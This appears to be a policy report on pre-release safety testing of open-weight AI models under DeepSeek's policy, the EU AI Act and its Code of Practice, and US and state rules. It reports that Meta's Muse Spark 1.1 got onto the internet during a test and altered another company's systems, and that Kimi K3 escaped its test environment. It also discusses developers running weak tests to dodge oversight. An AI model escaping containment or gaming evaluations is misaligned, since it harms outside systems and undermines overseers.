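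A promise to withhold dangerous models changes little for a developer that bears half the harm they cause. The developer would withhold such a model anyway, so it already wants an accurate test.

Deciding separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights makes DeepSeek's promise easier to keep. Suppose the developer with a 5% share can host the dangerous model instead of publishing it, as in the earlier example of staged release. If hosting brings in 60, the developer ends up with 55, compared with 50 from publishing, and has no reason to want a weak test. If hosting brings in only 40, it ends up with 35 and is again tempted to choose a weak test. DeepSeek already runs a website and an API, so it is better placed to keep this kind of promise than a company that only publishes weights.

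Relative tiers make a weak test particularly convenient because DeepSeek only has to declare its model weaker than someone else's, not harmless. In the Japanese institute's first run, the wrong settings made GLM-5.3 look worse than its predecessor. A developer that made the same mistake with its own model could honestly put it in L1. A less honest developer could get the same result by putting more effort into testing its rivals' models than its own.

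The tiers also improve testing by requiring DeepSeek to compare its models systematically with others in each risk area, which most developers still don't do. They reward developers for removing dangerous knowledge as well, because a model that never learned hazardous biology stays in L1 for biology and avoids the extra conditions.

A commitment can also influence people inside the company. A researcher who finds something alarming can point to the policy and ask for the committee's approval, which is easier than arguing for a delay without a policy to cite. This may be the policy's largest effect on testing, and it is the hardest to observe from outside.

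### How anyone would notice a breach

Anyone could spot some breaches on the day of release, such as DeepSeek publishing weights with no statement in the model card, or with one that covers only three of the four areas. The first model card under the policy will show whether "a summary of results" means scores and methods or just a sentence of reassurance.

Outsiders can also check whether DeepSeek understated a model's abilities by downloading the weights and comparing the model with other open models. They would probably catch a large error about hacking ability within weeks, but an error about biology could go unnoticed for much longer. Even a clear discrepancy would not prove a breach, because DeepSeek could say it had used different tests or compared the model with a different set of models.

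Outsiders would probably learn whether the committee approved a release, and whether the L3 margin was wide enough, only through a leak, a lawsuit or an inspection. Publishing the tier and a one-page account of the committee's reasons would make both easier to check without giving attackers useful detail.

DeepSeek could also avoid breaching its framework by changing it. It says the framework can evolve, which is sensible while the science is moving so quickly, but a company could also loosen a tier shortly before a release that would have failed it. Liu writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep self-imposed promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

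Outsiders also have trouble telling when a developer keeps the promise. If DeepSeek holds back a dangerous model and says nothing, it gets no credit. If it kept a model available only through its API long after releasing the weights of weaker ones, that would hint that it was holding the model back for safety, but the reason could just as well be commercial.

### Why DeepSeek acted in December 2026

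DeepSeek gives rising capability as its reason for the policy. The policy opens by describing a sharp increase in model capabilities and growing research suggesting that leading models may already pose systemic risks. Other developers were saying similar things. OpenAI had said on 18 November that it paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a speed limit on AI self-improvement. DeepSeek's statement is direct evidence for this explanation, although a company would probably give this reason whatever its motives. V4 Pro was behind the frontier, so DeepSeek was probably thinking mostly of its next models.

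Bad findings from outsiders may also have contributed to DeepSeek's policy, but Concordia AI's assessment and the policy were more likely parts of one plan. Concordia published the assessment a week before the policy came out, and DeepSeek now promises to test for the gap Concordia found between V4 Pro with and without filters. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) told French companies that the results raised questions about running the model themselves. But DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment, and it could hardly have written the policy and set up a committee in a week.

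Earlier criticism of DeepSeek had less visible effect on its policies. CAISI published an unfavourable report in September 2025, and FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found in May that V4 Pro's safeguards were very weak. DeepSeek published no such policy after either report. However, Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one, so DeepSeek may have responded by changing the model before its policies.

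Access to foreign markets is a plausible motive for DeepSeek's policy. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having barred the company's app from government devices in 2025. The EU AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", and Concordia AI mentions in its assessment that the European AI Office had invited it to a workshop on outside evaluators. DeepSeek therefore had something to gain abroad, but this evidence doesn't establish that foreign customers or regulators prompted the policy.

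The evidence for pressure from Beijing is also circumstantial. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that state support for open-weight models might not last, which gives developers a reason to look responsible. Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee wants open-source developers and communities to strengthen their rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses. Neither source connects these pressures to DeepSeek's decision.

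The policy's text suggests that China's own AI safety community also influenced it. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red lines drawn up by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's case for openness also closely resembles the one Tse and colleagues had published with Z.AI only weeks before. Both list faster research, economic innovation, transparency and local control of data, and both end by arguing that open models offer customisable defences and so reduce reliance on any single point of failure. The close overlap suggests that DeepSeek either borrowed from the framework or took advice from the same people, and that voluntary recommendations can shape a competitor's promises.

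## Duties under the EU AI Act

DeepSeek can loosen its own policy at any time, but it cannot change the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks, whether they host the models or publish the weights. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

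### Which models carry the extra duties

Under Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

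Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also uses training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the European Commission, the developer must then notify the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, without delay. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

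A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, and two trillion more tokens would put it over. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model with the most detailed public capability test, took 2.1 million processor-hours to train. If each processor performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a rough estimate of the total is 3 × 10²⁴, well below the level at which the Act presumes that testing is necessary.

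The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, like DeepSeek's tiers, and this may help developers that trail the frontier. The developer of a model released in 2026 could argue that it does not match the most advanced models, even if it exceeds the threshold and is more dangerous than anything available in 2025. The Commission need not accept that argument. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. A popular open-weight model could qualify for that reason, but the Commission would have to notice and designate it, probably after people had already copied the weights.

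### What open-source models escape

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train it.

Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for open-source models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The waived technical documentation includes the testing process and evaluation results, so an exempt developer doesn't have to keep a record of its tests for the authorities. But Article 53 does not require dangerous-capability tests, so the exemption has little direct effect on whether a developer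 runs them.

Some open-weight models don't qualify for the open-source exemptions. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* reports that a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 might fail for a similar reason, because it requires very large hosts to pass a security review.

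The exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. It mainly removes transparency duties, and publishing a model already provides some transparency. But publishing a dangerous model does not make it safer, so there is no similar reason to excuse its developer from testing.

### The duties in Article 55

Developers of systemic-risk models have four more duties. *GPAI models*, a compliance guide, quotes Article 55 on the first three. First, developers must evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting tests where testers deliberately attack it (adversarial testing). Second, they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Third, they must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Fourth, they must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

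Article 55 does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much effort it must put into them. Most of the detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which independent experts wrote. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for developers to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

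### Tests before release

The Code requires signatories to assess every systemic-risk model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's December policy covers nearly the same four areas, and its definition of loss of control closely follows the Code's, including the examples of self-replication, deception and power-seeking. This overlap is better evidence of European influence on DeepSeek than the shared phrase "systemic risk", although DeepSeek could have taken the wording from Concordia AI.

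Signatories to the Code must run a full assessment before they put a model on the market. Under the Code, a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a developer can't assess only the version that refuses harmful requests. The developer's evaluators must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. A signatory that publishes the weights would therefore struggle to justify skipping a worst-case fine-tuning test.

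The Code doesn't name that test or specify the attacker's budget. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. Another developer could assume an attacker with a thousand dollars and get a more reassuring result, though it would have to describe that assumption to the AI Office.

Testing teams need expertise, computing power and enough time. The Code describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods. Z.AI spent an additional two weeks testing GLM-5.3, half that time, though it had also tested the model earlier. Four weeks is a long time when rivals release models so often, so a developer that follows the Code has to start testing well before its planned launch.

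Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on them financially. They can proceed without such evaluators if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. They must then account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk.

A signatory can release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It chooses its own criteria, but for the four named risks these must include measurable tiers of capability. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or people disable the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the Code's options include withholding the model, restricting access, and withdrawing or recalling it. An open-weight developer can effectively use only withholding and restricting access, and must do so before it publishes the weights.

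The safeguards must suit the form of release and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. A developer that hosts its model could rely heavily on filters, but an open-weight developer would need safeguards that still work after the weights are published, such as removing hazardous material from the training data. The Code also lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safeguard. A dangerous model could therefore be acceptable to host but not to publish, as under DeepSeek's policy.

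### Reports to the AI Office

Before release, signatories write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. The report includes all test results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model uses its full abilities.

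The samples would help an expert spot a weak test. If the model kept refusing, or never called the scoring tool, as happened in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3, a few transcripts might reveal a problem that would not show in a model card giving only the final score.

The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them. Signatories can comply without publishing the evidence other researchers would need to repeat their tests.

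The timing of these reports suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. Developers must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but they don't need its approval first. A developer that the Office thinks is acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and submit the full one up to 15 business days later. If an official then finds a serious error in the tests of a hosted model, they can ask the developer to restrict it for everyone. With an open-weight model, the official could find the error up to three weeks after people started copying the weights.

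Staged release, in which a developer sells hosted access before publishing the weights, could give the Office more time. Selling hosted access puts the model on the market, so the developer must complete its first assessment by then. The Code then requires a new assessment before the developer makes available a deliberate change that undermines its earlier safety case. Publishing the weights arguably counts as such a change because the Code lists the form of release among the sources of risk, though this isn't explicit in the Code.

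### Monitoring what people do with the weights

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model after release. They can collect feedback, offer rewards for finding flaws, search public forums and known malware, and work with outside researchers. The Code also lists watermarks and other ways of tracing a model's output. Most of these methods are available to an open-weight developer, but none lets the developer see what happens on a private computer. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor and instead encourages developers to build in safeguards before release, document the model clearly and tell downstream users about the risks.

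The Code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, which they can do by publishing the weights. However, this access must include the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that has trained a version that never refuses may have to provide it to evaluators privately, because publishing only the ordinary model would not be enough.

If a model contributes to a serious incident, a signatory must send an initial report by these deadlines, except in exceptional circumstances.

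| What the model contributed to | Days to report after learning of its involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 |

The deadlines also apply when the developer suspects it is reasonably likely that its model was involved. A host can search its own records, but an open-weight developer might never learn enough for the deadlines to apply. To limit this problem, the Code requires developers to check sources such as police reports, the media and research papers, and to give other people a way to report incidents. Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which could make developers a little less reluctant to look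 for incidents.

### Lighter duties for models like existing ones

If a model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", a signatory to the Code can skip the outside evaluation, the free access for independent evaluators, the six-monthly updates and the public summary. This spares a company from repeating expensive work for a slightly weaker version of a model it has already tested.

To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. It also must not introduce a materially different threat or have any known difference that would materially increase the risk. Safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model, so a developer that has tested a hosted model shouldn't use that model to excuse an open-weight version from outside evaluation.

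The developer also needs to know enough about the reference model. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough about its own models, but for another company's model it needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. Downloading the weights of an open-weight model helps but may not be enough, since most open-weight developers keep their training data and code private.

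The rule is weaker for older models. A model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless someone has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore compare its new model with an old one it had barely tested. The comparison would limit any increase in capability but would not show that the old model was safe to publish.

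The Code also exempts signatories from its security rules for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Protecting such a model from theft does little good if a thief can download a better one. But the comparison could be misleading if the exempt model is weaker overall but unusually good at hacking. Each stronger open-weight release therefore lowers the level of security that the Code requires of other companies.

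For a model that isn't exempt, the security duty lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, so it matters to open-weight developers too. If someone stole the weights during testing, the developer could no longer keep them private by withholding the model.

### Which open-weight developers signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the companies that have signed the code. The signing status of the best-known developers that publish the weights of at least some of their models was as follows in September 2026.

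| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the full Code | Amazon, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI |

Meta refused to sign the code of practice, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Chinese companies that lead open-weight development haven't signed either. Some signatories may never have trained a systemic-risk model, in which case the Safety and Security chapter doesn't affect them. Amazon's signature matters more because of its Ergo model.

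A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means. It loses the convenience of a recognised method, and outsiders have a harder time knowing what standard it follows.

Chinese developers have reasons both to comply with the Act and to avoid complying. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that European companies are turning to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and can run locally. Siemens, for example, has built Alibaba's Qwen into its product software. A developer that sells to large European customers has more to lose by ignoring the Act than one that only publishes weights. However, the article also argues that complying with EU rules could expose Chinese developers to China's restrictions on sending model weights abroad. The article is mainly about a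 separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, and it is less reliable on the details of the Act, since it gives a threshold of 70 billion parameters that the Act does not contain.

### What the duty does to the incentive

A duty to disclose can discourage developers from testing if testing is optional. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them and to mitigate the risks, so they can't comply by running a test and ignoring a bad result. These requirements have the greatest effect on developers that bear little of the harm from their models, because they have the least reason to test without a law.

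In the decision model, the open-weight developer that bears 5% of the harm has an expected net payoff of 95 if it releases its AI model untested. If an honest test costs 2 and the law requires withholding a dangerous model, the developer earns 100 nine times in ten and always pays for the test, so its expected net payoff falls to 88. Compliance therefore costs it 7 on average.

The developer will comply if it expects to lose more than 7 by breaking the law. The fine therefore has to exceed 14 if the chance of being fined is one in two, and 70, which is most of the profit from the release, if the chance is one in ten. A developer that bears half the harm values the test at 40, so it would run the test without any threat of a fine.

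A developer could instead run a weak test that never finds danger. If that test costs 1, the developer with the 5% share ends up with 94, which is 6 more than after an honest test. The threat of a fine will improve its testing only if the AI Office can recognise a weak test and makes the expected penalty for running one greater than 6. If the Office only checked whether a report exists, it would encourage weak testing.

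The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. A small company might reasonably expect a regulator to ask for far less than the maximum.

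### Where the duty may not reach

The Act applies to developers outside the EU that supply models to the EU market, but enforcing it against them may be hard. A Chinese company with no European office or assets might ignore a fine. It could also release the model under a licence that bars Europeans from using it, but they could still download a copy from somewhere else. The Commission has more influence over a company that sells API access in Europe or wants large European customers for its next model.

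An order to withdraw the model could stop the developer's European service and perhaps make the main download sites remove the weights, but private copies would remain. The order would therefore mostly punish the developer and warn other developers. Developers who expect such orders have a reason to test their next model.

Regulators may also not know which models exceed the compute threshold, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. Open weights help a little because anyone can count the parameters, so an outsider mainly has to estimate the amount of training text and any later training. The AI Office can also demand the figures. A developer that underreports them takes a legal risk, but the Office first needs a reason to doubt them.

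A developer can legally avoid the presumption by keeping training just below the threshold. In the earlier example, it would only have to use 40 trillion tokens instead of 42 trillion, and few users would notice the difference. It could then improve the model's hacking skills with a small amount of specialised training. The Commission can remedy this by designating such models, but how much this helps with open weights depends on how quickly it acts.

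Companies that modify a model after release create another gap. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the Commission has given indicative criteria for when a modification produces a new model. A criterion based on computing power would probably miss modifications that remove refusals, because these can cost just tens of dollars. A criminal who removes refusals would ignore the Act anyway. METR's example of the honest biology start-up is the harder case, because the original developer may not have tested for the abilities that the start-up adds, and the start-up may have no duty to test for them.

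Providers have more time to comply for older models. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 fall into this group, while gpt-oss came out three days after the cutoff. By the deadline, people will have been able to copy the older models for more than two years, so testing them that late could only warn defenders or influence the next release.

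It is also uncertain when the duties begin for a model that never leaves the company. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that the Act's definition excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) warns that models companies never release publicly may still fall under the Act. This dispute matters less for open weights, because publishing the weights in the EU makes the model available there. But it affects how early a developer must start testing and whether it must report an accident during those tests.

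### Enforcement since August 2026

Under Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to correct a problem, and Article 101 provides for fines. The Office has also opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on a model, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be particularly useful, since an employee may know that a test was weak when nobody outside the company can tell.

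The Office used its new powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. Huxiu reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies, but that the Commission did not publish the full list. Among so many recipients, some probably publish weights, but outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI received or answered a request.

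The main public pressure has been on hosts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. As of early December, the Commission had made nothing public showing that it had fined an open-weight developer or restricted an open-weight model. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of public action is weak evidence about what the Commission will do later. But open-weight developers have no example yet from which to judge the risk of a fine.

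Developers may judge the risk of enforcement to be low. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in October of the pace and resources of enforcement. A small team could still check a few developers thoroughly, especially with help from outside experts. It could also save some time by testing open-weight models without asking their developers for access.

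Enforcement is likely to be weakest when nobody reports a problem. Brando Benifei, who led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (quoted in 高). When someone misuses a private copy of an open-weight model, there may be no company that knows enough to write such a post.

### How much testing is proportionate

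EU law limits how much testing the Commission can demand. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (*Science*, 2026), Mougán, Morlock and colleagues explain that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim with some minimum effectiveness. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

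These conditions are useful in the easy cases. If a simple benchmark shows that a small model knows almost no biology, it is probably unnecessary to make its developer retrain it as an attacker would. For a model near the frontier, retraining may be the only way to find out what people could do with the weights, so a simpler test would not be as effective. The benefit is also larger for open weights because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

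Proportionality can support stricter tests as well as lighter ones, because a test that could never find a dangerous capability would not be suitable, however little it cost. Mougán and colleagues warn that regulators lack methods for deciding when a required evaluation is proportionate, which could lead to too little protection or too much burden. A developer could challenge an expensive fine-tuning test as disproportionate, and the Commission would need evidence that the test finds dangers that simpler ones miss.

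Critics of the Act can reasonably object that its duties will discourage open-weight release. A host can pay for testing, reports and outside evaluators from its subscription revenue, while a developer that gives its model away may have no such income. If compliance costs 10 and a developer expects to gain only 8 from publishing a safe model, it won't publish, and the public loses a useful model. The Code's requirement that safeguards survive fine-tuning adds a cost that a host can partly avoid.

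The threshold weakens much of this objection. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations is expensive, so most small developers and nearly all academic groups will stay below the threshold, where the open-source exemption makes open release cheaper. The Code also simplifies some duties for smaller companies. A developer that can afford to train a systemic-risk model can usually afford to test it, though losing several weeks to a rival may hurt more than paying for the tests.

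The duties ought to discourage some releases, since a law that never kept dangerous weights private would do little good. They do harm when safe models stay private because their developers can't afford to prove their safety or can't tell what the AI Office would accept as proof. Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral have all signed the Code, which suggests that large companies don't consider it incompatible with publishing weights. This is weaker evidence about a small company whose first model crosses the threshold, which might offer only hosted access or train a slightly smaller model.

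## Rules and government review outside the EU

Neither the United States nor China directly requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights, as the EU does for systemic-risk models. California and New York come closest, by requiring large developers to write and follow a testing policy.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer test before publishing weights? |
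|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Voluntary; text not public | No, and the review reportedly leaves out open-weight models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only as its own published policy provides, and only if it is a large developer with a very large model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as in California |
| China's rules for public AI services | In force since August 2023 | No; they require a safety assessment, mostly of content, before a public service opens |
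| Guidance from TC260, a Chinese standards committee | Voluntary | No |

### From watching to reviewing

American policy on open weights started from a 2024 NTIA report, which President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but did not rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, and to act if the risks grew. President Trump revoked Biden's order but also favored open models. CAISI's tests of models after release are the kind of monitoring NTIA recommended.

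In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the US government began to take an interest in models before release. Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in early June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release.

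The White House presented the framework to companies on 4 August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, among other things. Most public information about it therefore comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

Several of those people told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and excludes open models. It also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials asked for versions as close as possible to the public release.

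The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same briefing said they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that an open-weight model might also face review if it achieved a breakthrough in capabilities.

### How voluntary the review is

The order itself rules out mandatory licensing. The legal journal Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system anyway without a law authorizing it. But companies have reason to cooperate. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use. It also reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6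 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but OpenAI has itself confirmed the request. Both episodes came before the August framework, so they show the effects of government pressure more than those of the review as designed. A company that hosts a leading model can still reasonably expect a delay of a few weeks.

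### Who wanted open weights left out

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for Chinese companies allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones. Nvidia and its allies argued that open models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised uses. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by also winning an exemption from safety review.

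Mitchell's reporting fits this account. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing, although Mitchell does not report what they discussed. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests a different but compatible motive, that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

Supporters of the exclusion can also argue that review would not reach the most important open-weight developers. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said China "doesn't care about that". Reviewing only American open models would delay them while Moonshot and Alibaba released theirs on schedule.

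MacCarthy argues that rigorous testing should include open-weight models because publishing a model's weights does not make it any safer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing firm had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from rigorous testing for that reason. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

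Opponents of review often say that testing an open model's safety controls is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can get around a hosted model's controls too, for example by fine-tuning it. A stronger reply is that the government can test the model's capabilities instead of its refusals.

They also say that nobody can enforce a ban on open weights. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who points out that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would mostly stop law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that the law can be enforced against Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would make a banned model much harder to get. Peng is probably right that a ban would not stop determined attackers. But both arguments concern weights that are already public. If officials reviewed an American model before release, they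 would not have to track down public copies.

The competitive objection is harder to answer. MacCarthy proposes requiring any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules, and seeking China's cooperation on narrow risks. The sales requirement would need much more than a voluntary framework, and cooperation depends on the Chinese government.

The exclusion may affect few models for now. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best hosted models when it came out, so officials might not have called it state-of-the-art even if the framework covered open weights. The exclusion will matter more if an American company plans to release an open-weight model close to the frontier.

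### Reviewing hosts but not publishers

If hosting a model leads to a review and publishing its weights does not, some developers have a new reason to publish. Suppose the developer in the decision model that bears 5% of the harm would earn 100 from either form of release. If it hosts the model and adds safeguards where a test shows they are needed, it ends up with 99.4 on average, before the cost of the test. If it publishes the weights without testing, it ends up with 95, so it hosts.

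Now suppose a government review supplies the test for free but costs the developer 5 in delayed sales. Hosting then brings in 94.4, so the developer publishes the weights instead. The review was meant to make the most capable models safer, but in this case it leads the developer to choose the most dangerous form of release. The expected harm to society rises from 10 to 100, because nobody has tested the model or can correct the damage.

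A 12-day wait would not lead most companies that host their own models to release the weights instead. OpenAI, for example, earns far more from selling access to GPT-5.6 than it could by giving the model away. The incentive matters for companies that could choose either approach, such as Meta. The difference in rules also helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Some observers told Fortune (2026) that these companies will face fewer rules if they publish their weights.

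The review also affects how much a company tests before it hands over the model. A host that expects government experts to examine its model has a reason to find and fix problems first, since a problem found during the 30-day review could prolong it. The host might instead save money by leaving the testing to the government, but the government's hacking benchmarks are classified, so it would learn less about its own model. An open-weight developer has neither the pressure of a review nor the free testing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so many of them may not know what it tests for.

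Because the definitions are vague, a host could also avoid review by presenting its model as slightly short of state-of-the-art, which gives it a reason not to try hard to draw out the model's abilities. This might work for a company just behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is unlikely to work for those three, whose models the government will probably review anyway, according to Xinhua's report.

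An open-weight developer would face the same temptation if a capability breakthrough could bring its model under review. Its best strategy would be to avoid measuring the capability, or to publish the weights before officials changed the rules, because the framework reportedly does not cover open models once they are released. A clear announcement that the review will cover open weights above a stated capability level from a stated date would leave less room for either tactic than the current hints do.

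### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not exempt open weights. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

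Both laws cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to be covered. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with roughly 3% of the American threshold. OpenAI could therefore publish a similar model today without assessing or reporting on it under either law, even though its larger hosted models may be covered.

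A developer cannot restart the count of computing power with each new version, because the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But the laws apply to whoever used enough computing power to reach the threshold, so a start-up that retrains someone else's published model would normally have no duties under them.

How much a covered developer must publish depends on its revenue. If it and its affiliates took in no more than $500 million in the previous year, it has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as the release date, the languages, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer above that level must also:

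- publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, responds to the results, uses outside assessors and weighs all this when it decides whether to release a model;
- follow that framework;
- publish a summary of each model's risk assessments and their results, no later than the model's release.

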